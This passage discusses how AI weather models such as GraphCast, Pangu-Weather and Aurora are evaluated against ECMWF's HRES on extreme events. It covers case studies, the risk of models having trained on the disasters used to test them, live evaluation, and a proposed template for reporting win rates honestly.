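Pasche and colleagues compared AI weather models with HRES on three disasters, and the results differed for each. In the Pacific Northwest heatwave, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet up to six and a half days ahead. In the winter storm that cut power across Texas in February 2021, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were substantially better than HRES. In the humid heatwave in South Asia, the AI models lacked a variable they needed. Studying only one of these events could have led to a firm but wrong conclusion about the models.

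The heatwave result is more informative than usual because the team compared it with three weeks of the ordinary summer of 2022 in the same region. HRES had done worse than the AI models in that period, so the heatwave reversed the ranking. In forecasts more than a week ahead, every model did worse than in 2022. The AI models' errors reached three times their 2022 size or more, while HRES's at most doubled. This fits the idea that the AI models had trouble with conditions beyond their training data, but one heatwave and three weeks of an ordinary summer are too little data to confirm it.

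The verdict on a model can change even within a single storm. In *Building Trust in AI models for Extreme Weather*, McGovern reports the errors in forecasts of where Hurricane Ida would reach Louisiana in August 2021.

| Start of forecast (Greenwich time) | HRES | FourCastNet v2 | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August, midnight | 133 km | 33 km | 73 km |
| 28 August, noon | 59 km | 33 km | 33 km |
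| 29 August, midnight | 8 km | 8 km | 79 km |

HRES was the worst of the three in the first two forecasts and tied for best in the third.

A single case can prove that a failure is possible, and sometimes suggest why. Aurora's developers report that it beats ECMWF's physics-based model on 92% of targets, and its landfall errors for Hurricanes Sandy and Ian and Cyclone Amphan were at most 60 kilometres one to three days ahead. But it was wrong by more than 1,600 kilometres on Typhoon Hinnamnor. In Aurora's forecasts, a ridge of high pressure stayed intact and blocked the typhoon's turn north, so forecasters know which situations to watch for.

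But with only one failure in four cyclones, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. *Evaluating the Predictability of Selected Weather Extremes with Aurora* also doesn't uniformly compare Aurora with physics-based forecasts of the same events, because archived forecasts weren't available for all of them. It can't show whether another model would have done better on Hinnamnor.

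Pasche and colleagues themselves call case studies anecdotal, but recommend them for finding unexpected weaknesses. They also suggest that developers release full forecasts or trained models so that others can look for more weaknesses.

### Past events and live forecasts

The people who build the models can see a fixed list of past disasters. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, each with a 70% chance of catching any given freeze, and tests them on 14 past freezes. If their results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one version will catch 13 or more. The team could choose that version and report a success rate of about 93% or higher in good faith, but it would still have only a 70% chance of catching each new freeze.

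Models may also have trained on the disasters used to test them. McGovern and colleagues chose 2020–2024 because developers often leave those years out of training, but they ran the operational version of GraphCast, which had trained on HRES data up to 2021. The earlier cases, including the Pacific Northwest heatwave, therefore did not test it on unseen weather. Wang and colleagues start their list in 2022 to avoid this problem.

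The problem is worse with newer models. The operational WeatherNext 3 was trained on data covering every event in all three benchmarks. For their tests on 2024, Rasp and colleagues used a separate version trained up to the end of 2023. Only the 2024 cases in Extreme Weather Bench would be new to that version, which users don't get. McGovern and colleagues argue that developers should hold back all five years so that everyone can use the same test. That would help comparisons, but a weather service has reason to want its model trained on the latest data.

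RealBench tests published models on data from 2025, after their training had ended, and starts them from the kind of data forecasters have in real time. This removes two advantages AI models often have in tests. Li and colleagues conclude that strong scores against ERA5 don't guarantee that a model is ready for operational use.

A live evaluation is a stricter test because it collects each forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Nobody can train on the answer or choose the cases afterwards, and late or faulty input data count against a model as they would in service. For WeatherNext 3, Google cites live evaluations by Brightband, which also helped create Extreme Weather Bench. Google's developer guide doesn't include any figures from these evaluations or any account of how the model did on extremes.

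Live evaluation is slow because extreme events are rare. Extreme Weather Bench lists an average of about nine heatwaves and three freezes a year. At that rate, collecting 30 heatwaves would take more than three years and collecting 30 freezes would take more than ten, and by then the developers would have replaced the model several times. A practical compromise is to use past events to find weaknesses and live forecasts to check that the fixes work. Evaluators can also add each year's new disasters and near misses to the list by the same rules.

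### A template for reporting a win rate

Reporting five more facts alongside a win rate would make it much harder to misread. The table applies them to the claim in Google's developer guide that GraphCast outperformed HRES in over 90% of "tested cases and variables". The middle column draws on the tests of GraphCast described earlier, which come from different years and versions of the model.

| What to report | GraphCast compared with HRES | Google's guide |
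|---|---|---|
| Targets lost | 9.7% of 1,380, mostly in the stratosphere; rain not scored | Not stated |
| Size of the wins | Median error 15% lower one day ahead, mean 9.2% lower | Not stated |
| Results on named extremes | Hottest 2%: better at five and ten days, worse at 12 hours. Heat records over land in 2022: missed 70%, compared with 47% for HRES | "Particular skill" for cyclones, atmospheric rivers and extreme temperatures, without figures |
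| Results by similarity to the training data | Tested on later years, but without separate results for familiar and unfamiliar weather | Not stated |
| Cost ratio at which the ranking flips | For warnings of heat records over land, about 3 | Not stated |

The last figure is a break-even point like the one between HRES and Aurora. For every 1,000 heat records in 2022, GraphCast missed 230 more than HRES but raised 692 fewer false alarms.

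Similarity to the training data is hardest to report for weather. Protein benchmarks already sort their cases by it, but a weather evaluator would have to measure how much each event differs from its closest match anywhere in the world in the training data, since a local record may be ordinary weather somewhere else.

Google's guide is a summary and links to the technical papers, which contain the losses and much of the detail. It couldn't have included the results on records when GraphCast came out, because other researchers produced them years later. But a summary can be honest and still be short:

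*GraphCast had a lower average error than HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets in 2018, typically by about 15% a day ahead, and lost mostly in the stratosphere. In 2022 it missed 70% of heat records over land, compared with 47% for HRES, but raised less than a third as many false alarms.*
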